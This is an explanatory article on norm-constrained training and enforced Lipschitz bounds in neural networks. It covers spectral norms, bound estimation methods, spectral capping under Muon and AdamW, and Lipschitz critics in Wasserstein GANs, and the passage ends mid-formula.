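# Norm-constrained training and enforced Lipschitz bounds in neural networks

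## What a Lipschitz bound is and how a network gets one

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image, into another, such as a score for each possible label. Engineers fit it to data by adjusting its weights. Ordinary training does not limit how sharply the output can change with the input, so a change to the image that no person would notice can change the predicted label. Norm-constrained training methods keep the weights inside a chosen set throughout training. With a suitable architecture, this yields a Lipschitz bound, which is a proven limit on how far the output can move for a given change in the input.

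A function f has the Lipschitz bound K if ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ K‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y, where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The smallest such K is called the Lipschitz constant, and it equals the function's steepest slope. A function with bound 5 also has bound 600, so a correct bound can be too loose to be useful. The bound also depends on scale, since doubling all of a classifier's scores doubles K without changing its predictions.

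### Norms of a matrix

Most of the arithmetic in a network is multiplication by weight matrices, so we need to know how much a matrix can stretch a vector. For example, the matrix W with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) sends (1, 1) to (3, 3), which is three times as long, and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. It sends (1, 0) to (2, 1), which is about 2.24 times as long. W stretches every input by a factor between 1 and 3. These smallest and largest factors are the singular values of W, and the corresponding directions, those of (1, −1) and (1, 1), are its singular vectors.

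The largest singular value is the spectral norm, here 3. It is also the Lipschitz constant of the matrix in Euclidean distance, because Wx − Wy is W applied to x − y. Adding a constant vector, the bias, does not change the difference between two outputs, so it does not affect a single layer's constant. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which for W is √10, or about 3.16. It also equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, √(9 + 1), so it is never smaller than the spectral norm. The matrix sign, or msign, which is used later, sets every nonzero singular value to 1 and keeps the singular vectors. The msign of W is the identity matrix.

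A vector's Euclidean length depends on how many entries it has as well as how large they are. A layer that takes 1,024 numbers to 4,096 numbers of the same typical size doubles the vector's length. The RMS norm removes this effect by dividing the length by the square root of the number of entries. The RMS-to-RMS norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it raises the RMS norm of a vector. *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere* (2026) gives it as the spectral norm times the square root of the ratio of input width to output width. A matrix whose RMS-to-RMS norm is 1 does not raise the typical size of an entry. That norm corresponds to a spectral norm of 2 for the layer above and ½ for a layer from 4,096 numbers to 1,024. Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023) argued in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* that weight matrices and their updates should both follow this scaling if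 a network's internal representations are to keep developing at every width. They contrasted it with the usual rules based on Frobenius norms or entry sizes. Bernstein and Newhouse (2025), in *Modular Duality in Deep Learning*, assigned a norm to each type of layer according to its role.

### The parts of a network

The simplest network, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, alternates weight matrices with nonlinear activation functions, without which the layers would reduce to a single matrix. The most common activation is ReLU, which replaces negative entries with zero. Its slope is 0 or 1, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The constant is ¼ for the sigmoid and ½ for softmax, which turns scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Earlier papers had put both constants at 1, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) corrected them. The slope of GeLU, a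 smooth activation, reaches 1.1289, so *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) divides GeLU by that number. Squared ReLU has no Lipschitz bound because its slope grows without limit.

A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, giving x + block(x). The transformer, the architecture behind current language models, represents each token (a word or a piece of one) as a vector and passes these vectors through a long stack of residual blocks. In an attention block, weight matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. Softmax converts the dot products of queries with keys into weights, which determine how much of each value every token receives. An MLP block, which has two weight matrices with an activation between them, processes each token separately. Standard attention has no Lipschitz bound that holds for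 all inputs. Transformers also use activation normalization, which steadies training by rescaling vectors to a standard size. Layer norm rescales token vectors, and QK norm rescales queries and keys. Because normalization divides a vector by its own size, a tiny change to a very small vector can change the output greatly, so normalization has no Lipschitz bound unless the designer adds a small constant to the denominator.

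During training, an optimizer adjusts the weights using the gradient, the direction in which the error rises fastest. AdamW, long the usual choice for transformers, divides each weight's averaged gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's typical size. It handles each weight separately and does not control the spectral norm of a matrix's update. Muon works on the whole matrix. It averages the gradient and applies an approximate matrix sign to the result, using a short sequence of matrix multiplications called a Newton–Schulz iteration. Every update then has a spectral norm no larger than the learning rate (the step size), provided the approximation never pushes a singular value above 1. Both optimizers are usually used with weight decay, which shrinks all weights by a small fixed proportion at each step.

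### From single layers to a whole network

A network's Lipschitz bound can be computed from the bounds of its parts using two rules, both of which Luo and colleagues prove briefly. When functions are composed, their bounds multiply. For example, if f stretches distances by at most 3 and g by at most 2, then applying f and then g stretches them by at most 6. When functions are added, the triangle inequality implies that their bounds add. For an MLP whose activations have Lipschitz constant 1, the first rule gives a bound equal to the product of the spectral norms of the weight matrices, called the product bound.

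In a ten-layer network, the product bound is 1 if every spectral norm is 1, about 58 if every norm is 1.5, and 1,024 if every norm is 2. At a hundred layers, norms of 1.5 give a bound of about 4 × 10¹⁷. Even a small excess over 1 in each layer makes the bound grow exponentially with depth, which explains the interest in holding norms at exactly 1.

Residual connections can make the bound grow even when no matrix in the network has a norm above 1. A block with constant 1 inside an ordinary residual connection gives a bound of 1 + 1 = 2. Newhouse and colleagues point out that this bound is exact if the block is the identity, since the output is then 2x. Ten such connections in sequence again give a bound of 1,024. More generally, a layer of the form Hx + Gφ(Wx), where the activation φ has slope at most β, has the bound ‖H‖ + β‖G‖‖W‖, which *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization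 and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) derives from the same two rules.

To remedy this, Newhouse and colleagues use a weighted average, (N − 1)/N · x + 1/N · block(x), for a network of N layers. If the block has Lipschitz constant 1, so does the residual connection. In a ten-layer network whose blocks have constant 2, each layer contributes a factor of 1.1, so the network's bound is about 2.6.

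### Why the product is only an upper bound

The product bound covers the worst case, in which each layer's output lies along the direction that the next layer stretches most. Let V be the matrix with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2). Like W, it has spectral norm 3, but it stretches (1, −1) threefold and leaves (1, 1) unchanged, the reverse of W. Applying W and then V therefore multiplies every vector by exactly 3, while the product bound is 9.

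Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, analysed how much this misalignment loosens the product bound. In an idealized case, where each matrix has one dominant singular value and the singular vectors are random, their refined bound is smaller than the product bound by a factor of about π for every activation layer. They then trained small ReLU networks on two-dimensional inputs, where a grid search gives a very good approximation of the true constant. With four layers, the product bound was 33 and the grid search gave about 6.6. With ten layers, the product bound was 19,248 and the grid search gave about 17. For AlexNet, an early image classifier, the product bound was 36 million, but how far this exceeded the true constant was unknown.

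All of these networks had unconstrained weights, which limits what one can infer from them. If every weight matrix is square and has all its singular values equal to 1, no matrix stretches one direction more than another, and the product of the matrices has norm exactly 1. Any remaining slack in the bound comes from the activations, but it can still be large. In *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) give the example y = ReLU(1000x), z = ReLU(−1000y). The product bound is a million, but the true constant is 0 because y is never negative, so z is always 0. They also argue that training under a limit on the product bound, with an activation built from cosines and sines, removes much of the looseness. For most of the bounds they tested in classification, their networks reached lower cross-entropy than networks built on more elaborate bounds.

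Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is intractable in general. Scaman and Virmaux proved that the problem is NP-hard even for a two-layer ReLU network, so no polynomial-time algorithm solves every case unless P = NP. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) shows, under a standard complexity assumption, that no fast algorithm can guarantee a tight estimate when distance is measured in the ℓ1 or ℓ∞ norm. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), Froese, Grillo and colleagues extended the exact result to every p-norm and showed that approximation is also NP-hard for three or more layers. Under a similar assumption, enumerating the regions on which the network is linear is essentially the best possible method, and the number of regions can grow exponentially with both depth and input dimension. These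 are worst-case results, so particular networks may still be easy, and in two dimensions a grid search works well enough.

### Tighter bounds by semidefinite programming

Between the product and the exact constant there is room for better bounds that a computer can still find. The best known method is LipSDP, from Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*. It uses a fact that the product bound throws away. If the input to a ReLU neuron changes by d and its output by e, then e is no larger than d, and it also never has the opposite sign. Both facts fit in one quadratic inequality, e(d − e) ≥ 0. For σ(3x) − σ(2x), with σ any activation of slope between 0 and 1, the addition rule gives a bound of 5, whereas taking the signs into account gives 3. (With ReLU the true constant is 1, so some slack survives.)

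LipSDP takes this inequality for every neuron, multiplies each by a nonnegative number, and adds them up. It then searches for the multipliers that prove the smallest bound on the whole network. This search is a semidefinite program, an optimization problem in which a symmetric matrix must have no positive eigenvalues, and standard solvers find its global optimum. One version has a multiplier for every neuron, and a faster version with a single multiplier per layer gives a looser bound. Fazlyab and colleagues also proposed a version that couples pairs of neurons to get a tighter bound. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli, Koch and colleagues, 2020) refuted this coupled version, but the version with one multiplier per neuron remains valid. The counterexample is a network with two hidden neurons that closely approximates a cosine, so its Lipschitz constant is about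 1, yet the coupled version certifies bounds arbitrarily close to 0.

Fazlyab and colleagues reported that their bounds nearly matched the true constant on networks trained to classify handwritten digits. This result calls for some caution because they compared their bounds with the norm of the product of all the weight matrices, which they treated as a lower bound on the true constant. For ReLU networks, that norm can exceed the true constant. In an example from Kuang and colleagues, the norm is a million and the true constant is zero. LipSDP also ignores biases, which can determine whether neurons reinforce or cancel each other.

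The greater obstacle is computing time. With one multiplier per neuron, computing the bound took about 5 seconds for a single hidden layer of 500 neurons and about 12 minutes for one of 3,000. Later methods split the problem into smaller pieces, and *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) describes the bounds of one of them, ECLipsE, as nearly as tight as LipSDP's. Even so, *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes the whole family as much less scalable than multiplying norms. Kuang and colleagues found a faster way to improve on the product bound. In a ReLU network, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number changes the product bound but not the function. On a three-layer digit classifier, the plain product was 26.78 and ECLipsE reached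 17.88 in nearly five minutes. Searching for the best rescaling gave 21.94 in 31 seconds, more than half of the improvement. For transformers, Newhouse and colleagues kept to the two composition rules for simplicity.

### Sensitivity to weights, and the sets that limit them

The bounds so far limit how much the output changes when the input changes and the weights stay fixed. In training, the weights change, and the sensitivity that matters is to those changes. *Scalable Optimization in the Modular Norm* (2024) treats the two sensitivities separately, requiring each module to satisfy one inequality for changes in its weights and another for changes in its inputs. The two are still linked, because sensitivity to early weights depends on the input sensitivity bounds of all later layers, as well as on the size of the input. For example, if the first matrix of a two-layer ReLU network changes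 by D, the output for input x changes by at most ‖W₂‖‖D‖‖x‖, where W₂ is the second matrix. Bounding input sensitivity is useful against manipulated inputs, while bounding weight sensitivity is relevant to stable training and to storing weights with fewer digits.

Training can limit norms with a penalty or a hard constraint. A penalty adds a term to the training error that grows with the norms, and the optimizer trades it off against accuracy, so it doesn't guarantee any particular norm in advance. A hard constraint keeps the norms within a set limit after every training step. Pauli and colleagues built both versions around the LipSDP bound and noted that tightening the limit generally worsens the fit to the data. Whether a method acts as a penalty or a constraint can depend on the optimizer. Weight decay of strength λ only discourages large norms under AdamW, but under Muon, whose steps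 have limited norm, it keeps the spectral norm from growing past 1/λ.

The choice of set decides what a hard constraint guarantees. For a matrix with m rows and n columns, with r the smaller of the two:

| Constraint set | Condition | Resulting spectral norm |
|---|---|---|
| Unit spheres for single vectors | every row has length 1 | between 1 and √m |
| Frobenius sphere of radius R | Frobenius norm is R | between R/√r and R |
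| Spectral ball of radius R | spectral norm is at most R | at most R |
| Spectral sphere of radius R | spectral norm is R | exactly R |
| Stiefel manifold | columns are orthonormal | exactly 1 |

All of these limit the spectral norm, but the first two do so loosely. A square matrix with 1,024 rows of length 1 has Frobenius norm 32. Its spectral norm is 1 if the rows are mutually perpendicular and 32 if they are all the same. The constraint permits both, so the guaranteed bound must use 32 for each layer, which gives 32¹⁰, or about 10¹⁵, over ten such layers. Such constraints may still help training, but they give poor Lipschitz bounds.

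The spectral sphere fixes the largest singular value, and the spectral ball caps it. Both leave the other singular values free to be small. The Stiefel manifold fixes all singular values at 1, so the matrix preserves the length of every input. This requires at least as many rows as columns. A matrix with more columns than rows can have orthonormal rows instead, and it still has Lipschitz constant 1 but sends some directions to zero. The RMS-to-RMS norm also depends on the matrix's shape. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 1,024 orthonormal columns has an RMS-to-RMS norm of ½, so it must be multiplied by 2 to bring that norm to 1.

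## Measuring and capping the spectral norm during training

Keeping a weight matrix inside a spectral ball requires knowing its largest singular value after every update. A singular value decomposition (SVD) gives all the singular values and vectors, but it runs inefficiently on graphics processors. In *The Polar Express*, Amsel, Persson and colleagues (2025) trained a small GPT-2 language model with Muon, and each training step took twice as long when they computed every matrix sign by SVD. Practical methods therefore estimate the norm from a few multiplications, or change the singular values without computing them.

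### Power iteration

Power iteration estimates the spectral norm by repeatedly multiplying a vector by W and its transpose, starting from a random vector u. Each round multiplies u by W and rescales the result to length 1 to get v, then multiplies v by Wᵀ and rescales again to get a new u. The length of Wᵀv before rescaling is the estimate. Each multiplication enlarges the part of the vector along the top singular vector more than the rest, so the vector gradually turns in that direction. For the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), whose norm is 3, starting from u = (1, 0) gives an estimate of 2.864 after one round and 2.998 after two.

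Convergence is slower when the two largest singular values, σ₁ and σ₂, are closer together. Each round multiplies the unwanted part of the vector, relative to the wanted part, by (σ₂/σ₁)². That factor is 1/9 in the example. If σ₂ is 99% of σ₁, the factor is 0.98 and it takes about 35 rounds to halve the unwanted part. Slow convergence affects the singular vectors more than the norm, because a vector between the top two directions still gives a norm estimate within 1% of the right answer.

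The usual scheme, from *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), stores a vector u for every layer, runs one round of power iteration from it at each training step, and divides the weight matrix by the resulting estimate of its spectral norm. One round is enough, according to *Deep Generative Modelling* (2021), because the weights change only marginally in one step and the old vector is still nearly right. Each round takes two matrix-vector products, which is very little computation compared with the rest of a training step. The optimizer in *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere* also caches its singular vectors.

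The drawback is that power iteration can underestimate the norm but not overestimate it, because the estimate is the factor by which the matrix stretches one particular vector, and the norm is the largest such factor. In exact arithmetic, starting at (1, −1) in the example would give an estimate of 1 at every step. Dividing by an estimate that is too small leaves the norm above 1. For instance, dividing the example matrix by 2.864 leaves a norm of 1.048. These errors compound with depth. If the true norm exceeds the estimate by 1% in each of 50 layers, the true product bound is 1.64 times the computed one. This may matter little during training, since later rounds improve the estimate, but a certificate based on power iteration can be false.

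*Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues, 2023) proposed an estimate that approaches the norm from above. The method replaces the matrix G with GᵀG, which squares every singular value, and repeats this several times. The largest singular value soon becomes much larger than the others, so the Frobenius norm, which is easy to compute, depends almost entirely on it. After s squarings, the estimate is the 2ˢ-th root of the resulting matrix's Frobenius norm. In the example, it is 3.162 before any squaring, 3.009 after one and 3.0001 after two.

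Because the Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm, Gram iteration gives a valid upper bound whenever it is stopped, apart from rounding error. After s squarings, the estimate for a matrix with r nonzero singular values is at most r^(1/2ˢ⁺¹) times the true value, which for r = 1,000 and nine squarings is an excess of less than 1%. Delattre and colleagues compared Gram iteration with power iteration on 100 random matrices of 2,000 by 1,000 entries. Power iteration had not fully converged after 2,000 rounds and took up to 5,000 in some runs, while Gram iteration always took fewer than 15. However, each round of Gram iteration multiplies two matrices, and the program has to rescale the matrix as it goes to prevent overflow, then undo the rescaling at the end.

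### Norms of convolutions

Most layers in image networks are convolutions, and for these it is less obvious which matrix to measure. The input is an n × n grid with m numbers, called channels, at each position. A convolution computes the output at each position from the surrounding k × k neighbourhood, using the same set of weights, called the kernel, at every position. This map is linear, so it has a matrix. For a 32 × 32 grid with 64 channels, the matrix is 65,536 × 65,536, although a 3 × 3 kernel contains only 36,864 weights.

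A common shortcut reshapes the kernel into a matrix R with m rows and k²m columns and measures the norm of R. *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* uses this method, which Delattre and colleagues describe as a loose proxy. R maps one neighbourhood to one output position. Since neighbourhoods overlap, each input value enters up to k² outputs, and the norm of the layer can lie anywhere between the norm of R and k times that norm. This shortcut, too, can therefore underestimate the layer's norm. For a single channel and a 3 × 3 kernel of ones, R has norm 3, but the layer makes a constant image nine times as bright. If training holds R at norm 1, a 3 × 3 layer may still stretch its input threefold, and ten such layers may stretch it 59,049-fold.

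*Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization* (2018) estimates a convolutional layer's actual spectral norm by running power iteration on the layer itself, with a convolution in place of multiplication by W and a transposed convolution in place of multiplication by Wᵀ. Each iteration takes more computation for larger images and kernels, and the estimate is still a lower bound on the true norm.

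The spectral norm of a convolutional layer can be computed exactly if the image wraps around, so that a kernel that runs off the right edge continues at the left. Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018), in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*, used the fact that such a convolution turns a wave pattern into a wave of the same frequency. It changes only how the wave is spread over the channels, and an m × m matrix describes that change. There are n² frequencies, so the layer's full matrix splits into n² small ones, whose singular values together are those of the layer. The computation takes two lines of code, a Fourier transform of the kernel followed by an SVD for each frequency. The time grows as n²m²(m + log n), compared with n⁶m³ for an SVD of the full matrix. With one channel, the singular values are the absolute values of the kernel's Fourier transform, and for the kernel of ones the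 constant wave gives the expected 9.

Convolutional layers usually pad the image with zeros instead of wrapping it around, so the Fourier value only approximates their spectral norm. For a k × k kernel, computing the value on a grid with k − 1 extra rows and columns gives a valid upper bound, because a border of zeros that wide keeps opposite edges from mixing.

To cap the singular values once they are all known, Sedghi and colleagues lowered every value above the limit to the limit and transformed back. The resulting kernel may cover the whole image, so they then set all weights outside the original k × k window to zero, which can push the norm above the limit again. Alternating the two operations would converge to a kernel that satisfies both conditions, but they ran the pair only once every so many training steps and found that the norm was often close to its target. The method therefore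 approximates a hard constraint well but does not guarantee it. *Spectrum Extraction and Clipping for Implicitly Linear Layers* (2024) objects to the whole approach because a convolution cannot have arbitrary singular values, since almost all of them come in equal copies. That is a sound objection to assigning each value freely, but a common cap treats equal copies alike, so the loss of accuracy here seems to come from cutting the kernel back to k × k.

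In Sedghi and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, capping the norms at 0.5 every 100 steps lowered the error of a 32-layer network from 6.2% to 5.3%. Capping the singular values of R at a well-tuned level gave the same accuracy, so the wrong norm can evidently work well as a regularizer, though not as the basis of a Lipschitz bound. Capping R was also slower. With a cap after every step, 10,000 steps took 14,490 seconds with an SVD of R and 11,004 seconds with the Fourier method, probably because the Fourier method's many small SVDs run in parallel.

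For wider networks the SVDs become the bottleneck, and Delattre and colleagues replaced them with Gram iteration at every frequency. On ResNet-18, an image classifier, this cut the time to compute the product bound from 185 seconds to 0.04 and gave the same result. They also tested an earlier method, Fantastic Four, which derives a bound from four rearrangements of the kernel and measures each by power iteration. It took half a second, and its bound for the network was about 60 times larger. For one layer it gave 2.03, while the reference value was 2.05. The reference also came from power iteration, which cannot overestimate the norm, so the true norm was at least 2.05 and 2.03 was not a valid upper bound.

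One pass through CIFAR-10 took 11.4 seconds without a penalty on norms above 1. Adding the penalty raised this to 31.9 seconds when the norms were computed with Gram iteration, 95 with power iteration on the convolution, and 6,750 with SVDs. On ImageNet, Gram iteration added only 5%, because the images are much larger and running the network takes most of the time.

### Acting on all singular values at once

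A method that measures only the largest singular value can only shrink the whole matrix or adjust that one direction. Odd matrix polynomials can change all the singular values at once. If W = UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition, then WWᵀW = UΣ³Vᵀ because VᵀV and UᵀU cancel, so the product cubes every singular value and leaves the singular vectors unchanged. In the same way, aW + bWWᵀW + c(WWᵀ)²W applies the polynomial p(x) = ax + bx³ + cx⁵ to each singular value, using only matrix multiplication. Even powers don't work here because WᵀW = VΣ²Vᵀ no longer contains U.

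Newton–Schulz iteration uses this to compute the matrix sign. It divides the matrix by its Frobenius norm, so that no singular value exceeds 1, and then applies p(x) = 1.5x − 0.5x³ repeatedly. This polynomial leaves 1 unchanged and increases every value between 0 and 1. Its slope at 1 is zero, so values already near 1 converge to it very quickly. In the example matrix, the division turns the singular values 3 and 1 into 0.949 and 0.316. The first reaches 0.996 after one step, while the second takes five steps to reach 0.997, passing through 0.459, 0.640, 0.829 and 0.958.

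The iteration starts slowly. A tiny singular value grows by a factor of only 1.5 per step, so a value of 0.001 needs about 17 steps to become large. The degree-five version, (15x − 10x³ + 3x⁵)/8, raises the factor to 1.875. Keller Jordan, one of the designers of Muon, searched numerically for a faster polynomial and found 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵. It more than triples small values but does not converge. It sends 1 to 0.70, and Amsel and colleagues observe that its error levels off at about 0.3.

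Their own method, Polar Express, uses a different polynomial at each step. Given an interval containing the singular values, it picks the polynomial that brings the whole interval as close to 1 as possible, computes the new, narrower interval, and repeats. Amsel and colleagues proved that this greedy choice minimizes the worst-case error of the whole sequence. The program computes the coefficients once, in advance, for singular values between 0.001 and 1. The last column of the table follows a singular value that starts at 0.001. It omits the small safety factors in the published code.

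| Step | a | b | c | Value after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.287 | −23.596 | 17.300 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 4.107 | −2.948 | 0.545 | 0.034 |
| 3 | 3.949 | −2.909 | 0.552 | 0.134 |
| 4 | 3.318 | −2.488 | 0.510 | 0.440 |
| 5 | 2.301 | −1.669 | 0.419 | 0.876 |
| 6 | 1.891 | −1.268 | 0.377 | 0.999 |

Newton–Schulz with the same degree and amount of computation would have brought it to only 0.023 after five steps. From the eighth step on, the coefficients equal those of Newton–Schulz, which is hard to improve on near 1.

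In Muon, the better approximation brought a modest gain. A GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters trained on a billion tokens reached a validation loss of 3.340, compared with 3.398 for Jordan's polynomial. On ten billion tokens, the losses were 2.913 and 2.921. Using more than six steps or an exact SVD didn't improve the results further. The number of steps hardly affected the running time, because the network's own computations take up most of it. A rough matrix sign is good enough for the optimizer, but a norm limit needs more accuracy because these faster polynomials overshoot. Five steps of Polar Express can leave singular values as high as 1.12, and Jordan's polynomial can leave them at 1.20.

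### Seven ways to change the spectrum

Newhouse and colleagues compared seven ways of constraining a weight matrix, including two of their own. Each is in effect a rule for changing the matrix's singular values. The table illustrates the differences using a matrix with singular values 1.1, 1.05 and 0.3 and a maximum permitted norm, sigma-max, of 1. In the two rows for weight decay, one step removes 10%.

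| Method | Rule | Result for 1.1, 1.05, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | shrink all by a fixed proportion | 0.99, 0.945, 0.27 |
| Spectral weight decay | shrink only the largest | 0.99, 1.05, 0.3 |
| Division by the norm | divide all by the largest | 1, 0.955, 0.273 |
| Projection towards orthogonality | move all to 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Spectral hammer | set the largest to sigma-max | 1, 1.05, 0.3 |
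| Spectral soft cap | apply a polynomial that lowers large values most | 1, 0.969, 0.300 |
| Spectral hard cap | lower those above sigma-max to sigma-max | 1, 1, 0.3 |

Dividing a weight matrix by its spectral norm always meets the target if the norm estimate is right, but it scales down every singular value even when only one is too large. Projection towards orthogonality also raises small singular values, so the matrix can no longer weight some directions more than others. This projection usually applies an odd polynomial such as (1 + β)x − βx³ to the singular values, and setting β = ½ gives Newton–Schulz.

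The spectral hammer finds the top singular vectors by power iteration and changes the weight matrix only along them. In the table, the norm is still 1.05 afterwards because a second singular value was also above the limit. Newhouse and colleagues designed the hammer for AdamW, whose updates tend to be concentrated in a few directions. Muon's updates have nearly equal singular values and can raise many directions at once, so the hammer cannot guarantee a limit with Muon. Spectral weight decay also acts only on the top singular direction, and it does not set a limit in advance.

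### When weight decay becomes a hard limit

Weight decay looks like the weakest method in the table, because it pays no attention to the norm. Yet under Muon, a decay rate of λ keeps the norm from growing past 1/λ. To see why, let η be the learning rate and suppose that no update has a spectral norm above η. One training step multiplies the weights by 1 − λη and adds the update, so by the triangle inequality

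‖W_new‖ ≤ (1 − λη)‖W‖ + η.

If ‖W‖ is at most 1/λ, the right-hand side is at most 1/λ − η + η, which equals 1/λ, so a matrix that starts within this limit stays within it. If the norm starts above 1/λ, each step multiplies the excess by at most 1 − λη, so the excess shrinks toward zero. With λ = 0.1, the limit is 10. The limit doesn't depend on the learning rate η, so it stays the same when a schedule changes η during training. Newhouse and colleagues credit this observation to Pethick and colleagues and suggest that it may explain why weight decay gave them better results with Muon than with AdamW.

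Newhouse and colleagues approximate Muon's matrix sign with a polynomial that never exceeds 1, so the spectral norm of each update is at most η. Jordan's polynomial can overshoot 1 by up to 20%, in which case the same derivation gives a bound of 1.2/λ.

AdamW limits only the typical size of an entry in a weight update, to about the learning rate η. A 1,024 × 1,024 update with entries ±η has spectral norm 32η if its rows are mutually perpendicular and 1,024η if they are all equal up to sign. A guaranteed bound must allow for the second case, so with weight decay λ it limits the spectral norm of the weight matrix only to 1,024/λ, which is too loose to be useful in practice. A sudden jump in the gradient can also make the update's entries larger than η.

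### The soft cap and the hard cap

Plain weight decay reaches its limit by shrinking every singular value at every step, including those far below the limit. The soft cap concentrates the shrinkage at the top. It applies x − αx³ and then x + αx³, where the strength α is a positive number. The cubic terms cancel, and what remains is

σ − 3α²σ⁵ + 3α³σ⁷ − α⁴σ⁹.

The first correction contains the fifth power of σ, so it is tiny for small singular values and substantial near 1.

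The value of α comes from the worst case, in which a singular value is already at sigma-max and the update raises it by the full learning rate. With sigma-max 1, learning rate 0.1 and no weight decay, the singular value reaches 1.1, and the cap must bring it back to 1. Setting the expression above equal to 1 at σ = 1.1 gives a quartic equation in α, whose smallest positive solution is about 0.159. With this α, a singular value of 0.3 becomes 0.2998. Dividing the whole matrix by 1.1 would also restore the limit, but it would lower 0.3 to 0.273, and in the worst case the matrix would need the same division again at the next step.

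Newhouse and colleagues proved that a suitable α always exists if the matrix starts within the limit and the updates are bounded, as Muon's are. The program recalculates α whenever the learning rate changes. At a learning rate of 0.01, α falls to about 0.058, so the cap weakens as the updates shrink. However, α is set at every step for the largest increase an update could cause, so the cap also shrinks singular values that the update has not raised. With α = 0.159, such a singular value drops from 1 to 0.936, and late in training the norms can drift somewhat below their limit. The method adds four matrix multiplications per weight matrix at each step.

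The hard cap aims at the exact rule, which replaces σ by the smaller of σ and a limit β. This minimum equals ½(β + σ − |β − σ|), and |β − σ| is β − σ times its sign, so the matrix sign can do the work. Writing O for msign(W), the capped matrix is

½[βO + W − msign(βI − OWᵀ)(βO − W)].

It takes two matrix signs, which at five steps of three multiplications each means about 30 multiplications.

The result is inexact because both signs are approximations. If the second returns 0.95 instead of 1, then with β = 1 a singular value of 0.3 becomes ½(1 + 0.3 − 0.95 × 0.7) = 0.3175, when the cap should leave it unchanged. The soft cap weakens as the learning rate falls, but this error stays the same size. Newhouse and colleagues warn that it can build up late in training, when the updates are too small to outweigh it.

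They also describe a mixture of weight decay and the hard cap. It changes only the singular values above β, moving each a fraction λ of the way toward β. If each update has spectral norm at most η, the weight's spectral norm settles at no more than β + η(1 − λ)/λ. For β = 1, λ = 0.1 and η = 0.02, this bound is 1.18, and it falls to 1 as the learning rate goes to zero.

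## Spectral normalization in image generators and reinforcement learning

Research on generative adversarial networks (GANs) introduced the practice of dividing each weight matrix by a running estimate of its spectral norm. A GAN has two networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, and the discriminator scores images as real or generated. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to separate real images from generated ones and adjusting the generator to raise the scores of its images. The generator's only training signal is the slope of the discriminator's score with respect to the image, so an accurate discriminator can still be useless for training the generator.

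A GAN's generator can get no indication of which way to move when real and generated images occupy thin regions that barely overlap, because a discriminator can then separate them perfectly while its score is flat around both groups. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) illustrates the problem with two parallel line segments a distance θ apart, one for real data and one for generated data. With the best possible discriminator, the classic GAN minimizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, which is log 2 for every nonzero θ and drops to 0 only when the segments coincide. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. In this example it equals θ, so it falls steadily as the segments approach each other.

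A duality theorem turns this distance into something a network can estimate. It is the largest possible value of

average of f over real data − average of f over generated data,

where f ranges over all functions with Lipschitz bound 1. The network that plays the role of f is called the critic. For the parallel segments, the best f falls by 1 for each unit of distance from the real segment, which gives θ. Without the bound, a critic with slope 1,000 would give 1,000θ, and there would be no maximum. A bound of K instead of 1 merely multiplies the result by K, so the critic needs a fixed bound but not a particular one.

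### Weight clipping and the gradient penalty

Arjovsky and colleagues imposed the bound by clipping every weight to the range from −0.01 to 0.01 after each critic update. Clipping takes almost no compute and guarantees some Lipschitz bound, but they called it "a clearly terrible way" to enforce one. As with AdamW's updates, matrices with the same limit on their entries can have very different norms. A 512 × 512 matrix with entries ±0.01 has spectral norm 5.12 if all its entries are equal and 0.23 if its rows are mutually perpendicular. Over ten layers, matrices of the first kind allow a bound of about 12 million, while matrices of the second kind shrink every signal to less than a millionth of its size. To come near the larger bound, the critic must use matrices that respond to a single direction.

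*On the regularization of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) argues that very few ReLU networks with clipped weights reach the Lipschitz limit that clipping implies, and that the best critic is almost never among them. In small experiments, Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) found in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* that clipped critics learned functions that were far too simple, and that their weights piled up at the two ends of the permitted range. In a 12-layer critic, the gradients grew or decayed exponentially from layer to layer at all three clipping thresholds they tried.

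Their alternative uses the fact that a differentiable function has Lipschitz bound 1 exactly when its gradient has length at most 1 everywhere. Checking every input is impossible, so they draw random points x on straight lines between real and generated images and add the penalty

10 · (‖∇D(x)‖ − 1)²

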